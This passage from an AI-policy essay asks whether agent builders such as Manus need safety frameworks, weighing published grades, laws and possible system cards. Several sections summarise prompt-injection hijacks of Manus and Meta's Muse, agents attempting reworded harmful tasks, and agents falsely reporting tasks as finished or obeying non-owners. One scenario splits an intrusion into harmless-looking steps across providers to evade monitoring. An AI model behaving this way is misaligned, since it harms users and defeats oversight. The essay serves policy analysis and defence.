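xAI's result is more relevant to what a company gains by publishing. Its framework is unusually specific in places. It defines a catastrophic event as one with a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it sets numerical thresholds for some tests. But xAI did not name anyone who decides whether to release a model, and it left itself room to go ahead if the expected benefits outweighed the risks that a benchmark had identified. Reviewers described its thresholds as "effectively non-binding" and gave the framework a D, one step above what Zhipu got for having none. They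 then failed xAI overall, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

If Manus or Zhipu published a similar document, it could expect similarly little credit. The reviewers gave higher grades to companies whose frameworks linked test results to required safeguards and said who was responsible, although they found faults in those frameworks too.

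### Western companies are weakening their promises

Leading Western developers have made their frameworks longer but their promises to stop less firm. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, and now promises to delay development or deployment only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

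Anthropic weakened its promise to stop development, arguing that the danger depends on what several developers do and that taking strong precautions regardless of competitors could be counterproductive. Under new commitments, it also publishes a risk report every three to six months and has an outsider check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures.

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers have released. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than theirs, and not increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley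 computer scientist on the panel, said on the institute's website that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Anthropic nevertheless received the highest framework grade of the nine. A B- from this panel means a framework is detailed and fairly well governed, but not that the company will stop when its rivals continue.

These changes weaken Western companies' example, and a Chinese developer could reasonably ask why it should adopt a promise that its competitors are abandoning. But they also make it more harmful for Chinese companies not to publish thresholds. If Anthropic will delay only while it is ahead, its decision depends partly on how close its competitors are and what they are likely to do. Without public thresholds from Chinese companies, Anthropic and everyone else have little reason to expect that those companies would stop.

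Western companies no longer publish frameworks entirely by choice either. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The institute noted that several companies had expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades increasingly reflect American law, just as Zhipu's may partly reflect Chinese law.

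### The limits of grading documents

Someone who reads only public documents cannot easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged this problem and said it had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Its survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Alibaba and DeepSeek may have safeguards that the reviewers never heard about.

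Staufer and colleagues sent every company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% responded, and only four made substantive comments. The researchers cautioned that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

Language is a less likely explanation for the missing Chinese frameworks because two native Chinese speakers checked the researchers' coverage, including frameworks published only in Mandarin. They could not have found anything that a company had shown only to its regulators, and this limitation may matter more in China because of its filing rules.

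The institute's choice of indicators is also open to criticism. In its information-sharing domain, companies get credit on one of the ten indicators for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement, backed by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Zhipu did well on both. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement, while nobody in the corporate leadership of the other eight companies did. Signing is some evidence of what an executive believes, but a company can oppose such a ban and still test its models carefully.

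Well-documented agents can still be seriously misused. Claude Code had an entry in every safety field, and the one for known incidents records that attackers used it in a cyber-espionage campaign. Anthropic had published its own account of that campaign, so customers could judge the company's response. Manus's customers had much less information. Neither group of evaluators attacked both agents under the same conditions, so their findings don't show which one resists attacks better.

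## Does a company that builds agents on other firms' models need its own framework?

Butterfly Effect did not train the foundation models behind Manus, so much of a framework like OpenAI's would concern work that other companies do. Whether Butterfly Effect needs its own framework depends on how much of the danger comes from what it adds to the models, and on whether the models' makers can still intervene once the agent is running.

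### The case against

A capability threshold for biological weapons concerns what a model knows and how well it can apply that knowledge. The company that trained the model can test this before release with full access to the model and help from specialists, both of which an agent startup usually lacks. If Butterfly Effect repeated Anthropic's biology tests on Claude, it would probably do them less well. A person who wanted help with such weapons could also bypass Manus and use a model directly.

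Shawn Wang argued on ChinaTalk that developers should build safeguards into the model itself, in the later stages of its training. Every product built on the model would then inherit them, so hundreds of startups would not each have to invent their own.

A policy on biological weapons is irrelevant to the dentist in Dean Ball's example, who has more ordinary worries. Ball noted that OpenAI's published rules require its models to follow the law, which is little help to a dental practice. If an agent harmed a customer, a court would have to divide the blame among the user who gave the instruction, the makers of several models and a company abroad. Ball doubted that American courts would do this well. He wanted businesses to agree in advance, by contract, on who would pay for which losses.

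Companies with frameworks also release agents with serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* reports that in November 2026 researchers showed in a laboratory that a malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations from Muse, Meta's personal agent, without triggering any request for approval. No real users were attacked. Meta trains its own models and has published a framework, but it addresses catastrophic harm, so a flaw like this one would not breach it. A Manus framework modelled on Meta's would do equally little to protect the dentist's patients.

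### What the agent builder adds

These arguments are weaker if a model becomes more capable, or easier to misuse, once somebody turns it into an agent. Butterfly Effect has added a great deal to the models it uses. With Manus 2.0 it released Cue, an app in which each agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email*. The agents can send messages, take the user's calls and spend money within a budget the user sets. In Manus itself, an incoming email or Slack message can now start a task automatically. Anthropic could not have tested these features when it tested Claude.

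*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such additions can improve an agent built on an open-weight Qwen model. The researchers gave the agent more attempts, refined its prompts and workflow, and in some cases retrained the model on its own successes. With eight GPU-hours, they raised its score on a set of hacking exercises to more than 40% above its starting level. This shows that a model's score depends on the software around it, but the exercises were fairly simple, so the result does not show that scaffolding can carry a model over a threshold for catastrophic harm. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay offers similar evidence from a short trial in which Manus outperformed Anthropic's own Claude-based computer-using agent.

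A model may also stop refusing harmful requests when it runs as an agent. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, gave models 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a browser. Models that refused such requests in a chat window often attempted them as agents. When people reworded the requests, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 and one running on o1-preview attempted 63. Both models are now old, and the agents may not have been able to complete the tasks they attempted. But the experiment is direct evidence against Wang's proposal to rely entirely on safeguards inside the model.

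Software outside the model can also make an agent safer. In August 2025 Anthropic ran 123 prompt-injection test cases against a version of Claude that works in the Chrome browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new protections and 11.2% afterwards. A startup using Claude through Anthropic's service would have had to build comparable protections for its own browser tools, and only testing could have shown how well they worked.

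Some failures appear only after an agent has been running for a while among people. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer, and twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or reported a task as finished when it was not. The paper documents cases and does not measure how often each failure occurs. Still, the agents had much the same tools that Cue's users now get.

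Manus has had documented flaws of its own. A researcher described one on Embrace The Red in 2025. *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the security firm Salt Labs found a way around Manus's guardrails that began with a single email. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* scored Manus 8.5 for the damage a hijacked agent could do and 2 for its defenses, and rated both "critical". Adversa sells AI security services, so it has some interest in alarming scores, but no one disputes that users can connect Manus to Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and the payment service Stripe, as it describes.

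Overall, there is good evidence that agent builders should test their agents and publish the results. The evidence that they need thresholds for mass-casualty weapons is much weaker, since nearly all the documented failures involve stolen data, agents disobeying their owners, or wasted money. Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, because an agent with its own computer can both explain an attack and carry it out.

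### Which models does Manus use?

The case against a framework depends on the agent's underlying model coming from a careful developer. Manus' *Data retention policy*, a declaration for Slack's app directory made some time after the launch, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and no longer Qwen. All three come from companies with published frameworks. The declaration is undated but appears to predate the split from Meta, and Manus does not seem to have published a newer list.

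Manus may not be able to keep using all three. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose ownership subjects them to control from China or other unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Meta's ownership of Manus solved this problem temporarily. In August 2026 Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and others bought Manus back for $2 billion, and Tencent became the largest shareholder by taking over the stake once held by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

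Manus does not appear to have disclosed what percentage each investor holds, so outsiders cannot check the 50% test. Anthropic also applies a broader test of control, and Beijing has already forced Manus to undo its sale. Anthropic would therefore have a reasonable case for ending Manus's access to its models, although there is no public sign that it has done so.

Manus is also recruiting a team to build a product for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model makers, according to 华尔街见闻's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue*. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, and none of the Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute graded had published a framework. The more Manus relies on such models, the less it can claim that their developers have already done the safety work.

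### One dangerous task, two kinds of model

Suppose a user asks a Manus-type agent to find weaknesses in a company's network and break in, falsely claiming to have the company's permission. The table shows who could carry out each step of a framework for this risk.

| Step | Claude, through Anthropic's service | An open-weight model on the builder's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold for cyber danger | Anthropic for the model, the builder for the whole agent | The builder, unless the model's maker has set one |
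| Test against it | Anthropic tests Claude, the builder tests the finished agent | The maker may have tested the original model, the builder must test its own version and the agent |
| Add safeguards | Anthropic trains refusals and screens requests, the builder restricts tools, the user limits access | The builder restricts tools and adds any screening, the user limits access |
| Watch for misuse | Anthropic sees what reaches Claude, the builder sees the whole task | The builder alone |
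| Stop | Anthropic can cut off the builder, the builder can suspend the feature, the user can end the task | The builder can close its service and the user can end the task, but nobody can recall the weights |

When a company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic does most of the expensive safety work. It has decided how much cyber ability is too much, and it can refuse a request or block the account that sent it. But the account belongs to the builder, which may have millions of users, and Anthropic may not be able to tell which one made a request. The agent's scaffolding may also have split a break-in into innocent-looking steps, such as listing the machines on a network or reading an error message. If it sends some steps to Claude and others to Gemini, neither Anthropic nor Google sees the whole plan.

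Manus has also signed agreements under which its model providers do not retain its data. This benefits customers, but a provider that keeps no record of past requests will find it harder to recognize an attack spread over a week. Only the company that builds the agent can see the user, the plan and every action together.

The builder is much less able to set and test a threshold. It can run a public benchmark of hacking ability on Claude with its own scaffolding and compare the score with the one Anthropic published for Claude alone. A large gap would be a warning, but the builder would need specialists to decide how much real damage it represents. It might also need Anthropic's permission to run the tests, since they involve requests Anthropic normally forbids.

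The maker of an open-weight model receives no requests and cannot cut anybody off, so the remaining safety work falls to the company building the agent. If that company does not screen requests or keep logs, nobody does. Any refusals trained into the model may also have weakened, since Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can erode them even when the training data is harmless. This matters most for models like Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking skills and, by Anthropic's account, weak safeguards.

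The builder's safeguards can achieve only so much, because a competent attacker will download GLM-5.3 instead of using Manus. They would mainly stop people who could not set up the model and its tools themselves, and a ready-made agent helps those people most.

The user has the least control over a dangerous capability and, in this example, is also the attacker. An honest user can prevent much ordinary harm by withholding passwords, setting a small budget and reading requests before approving them. The dentist can do all of that, but cannot find out how easily a stranger's email could hijack the agent unless its builder discloses it.

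### Where the law draws the line

California and the European Union both place their strictest duties on companies that train models. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

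SB 53 would not require Butterfly Effect to publish a framework, however much it earned, because as far as anyone knows it has not trained a model with anything close to 10^26 operations. Manus may soon meet the law's revenue threshold, though. By the end of June 2026 its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a full year, had reached $400 million to $500 million, according to 凤凰网's *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”* (2026). If Tencent's stake gave it control of the company, Tencent's much larger revenue would also count.

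The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models with systemic risk. By default, that category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks. Many show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which they write a framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office.

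A company that modifies another firm's model can become a provider too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a high threshold for this: the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Manus has not said exactly which Qwen models it fine-tuned, but Qwen2.5-72B is a plausible example. Alibaba trained that model, which has about 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took roughly 8 × 10^24 operations. To pass the threshold, Manus would have had to fine-tune the model on about 6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens would use about one six-thousandth of the threshold amount of computing power.

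Manus therefore almost certainly falls outside the EU's duties for model providers. An unusual exception applies when a company builds a model into a product sold in the EU even though the model's maker has clearly excluded that market. The Commission then treats the company as the model's provider. This could affect Manus if it switched to models whose makers have excluded the EU. Manus also has the lighter duties of any company that supplies an AI system in the EU, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, which is relevant to an agent that answers the phone.

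Both laws use training compute as a rough sign of danger, and it makes sense to regulate the few companies that create new capabilities. But a company could attach a browser, a wallet and a phone to the most capable open-weight model without having to write a framework, even if the model's maker had never written one.

Meta's ownership probably did not fill this gap. Meta wrote its Frontier AI Framework for the advanced models it develops, and Manus's declaration to Slack did not list any Meta model. Neither company appears to have said that the framework applied to Manus, or to have published a test of Manus against its thresholds. SB 53 did not extend Meta's duties to Manus either, because the law combines the revenue of affiliated companies but its duties still depend on who trained the model. Meta could have privately applied its own safety reviews to the agent, but it would not have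 had long to do so. By the beginning of June 2026 it had barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

### Options short of a full framework

Butterfly Effect could publish a system card describing the agent's tools and permissions, which actions need approval, how often prompt injections succeed against it, and whether it attempts harmful tasks that the underlying model would refuse. A useful first test might be about the size of Anthropic's for Claude in Chrome, which had 123 cases. A small security team could manage that. Repeating the tests as the agent changes would take more work. Manus 2.0, for example, runs on new scaffolding, so results from the previous version would be a poor guide to how it behaves.

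A system card could also embarrass the company, since an 11% success rate for attackers looks bad when a competitor publishes no figure. Customers would gain the most from it, because they could compare Manus with ChatGPT agent before connecting a mailbox. But a card only reports results, so the company could publish terrible results and still release the agent.

A short deployment policy would add promises about conduct. In a few pages, the company could commit to:

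- require the user's approval for payments, deletions and messages to strangers
- name a person who can suspend a feature
- give researchers an address for reporting flaws and a deadline for a reply
- state how much it will repay if the agent spends money wrongly
- run its own misuse tests before adopting a model whose maker has published none

The reporting promise would cost little and is overdue. Software companies normally give ordinary security flaws public identification numbers, but prompt-injection flaws often have no public record. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that even companies that reward researchers for finding such flaws have failed to disclose them. Repayment would cost more, whether paid directly or through insurance premiums, but it would put into practice Ball's idea of settling liability by contract.

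The promise about models would be the most expensive to keep. A startup competes partly by switching quickly to whichever model is cheapest and best, and Manus may need Chinese open-weight models if its American suppliers drop it. Each switch would require testing and perhaps a new system for screening requests. This promise would also do the most to prevent severe misuse, because the builder would have to do any checks the model's maker had not done. Butterfly Effect could afford the extra work after its October funding round, but a five-person startup might have to restrict its agent's tools instead.

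The least demanding option is a pledge to adopt a full framework once the company trains strong models of its own. Such a pledge requires almost nothing of the company now, so it protects almost nobody now. Zhipu's unkept Seoul promise is a reason to discount these pledges unless they come with a date or a measurable trigger. Training compute would be a poor trigger for Manus, since it could deploy a very dangerous open-weight model without training anything. The capability of the models it deploys would be a better one. For example, the company could promise to write thresholds for cyberattacks before it runs any open-weight model, whoever trained it, that matches the leading closed models on public hacking benchmarks.
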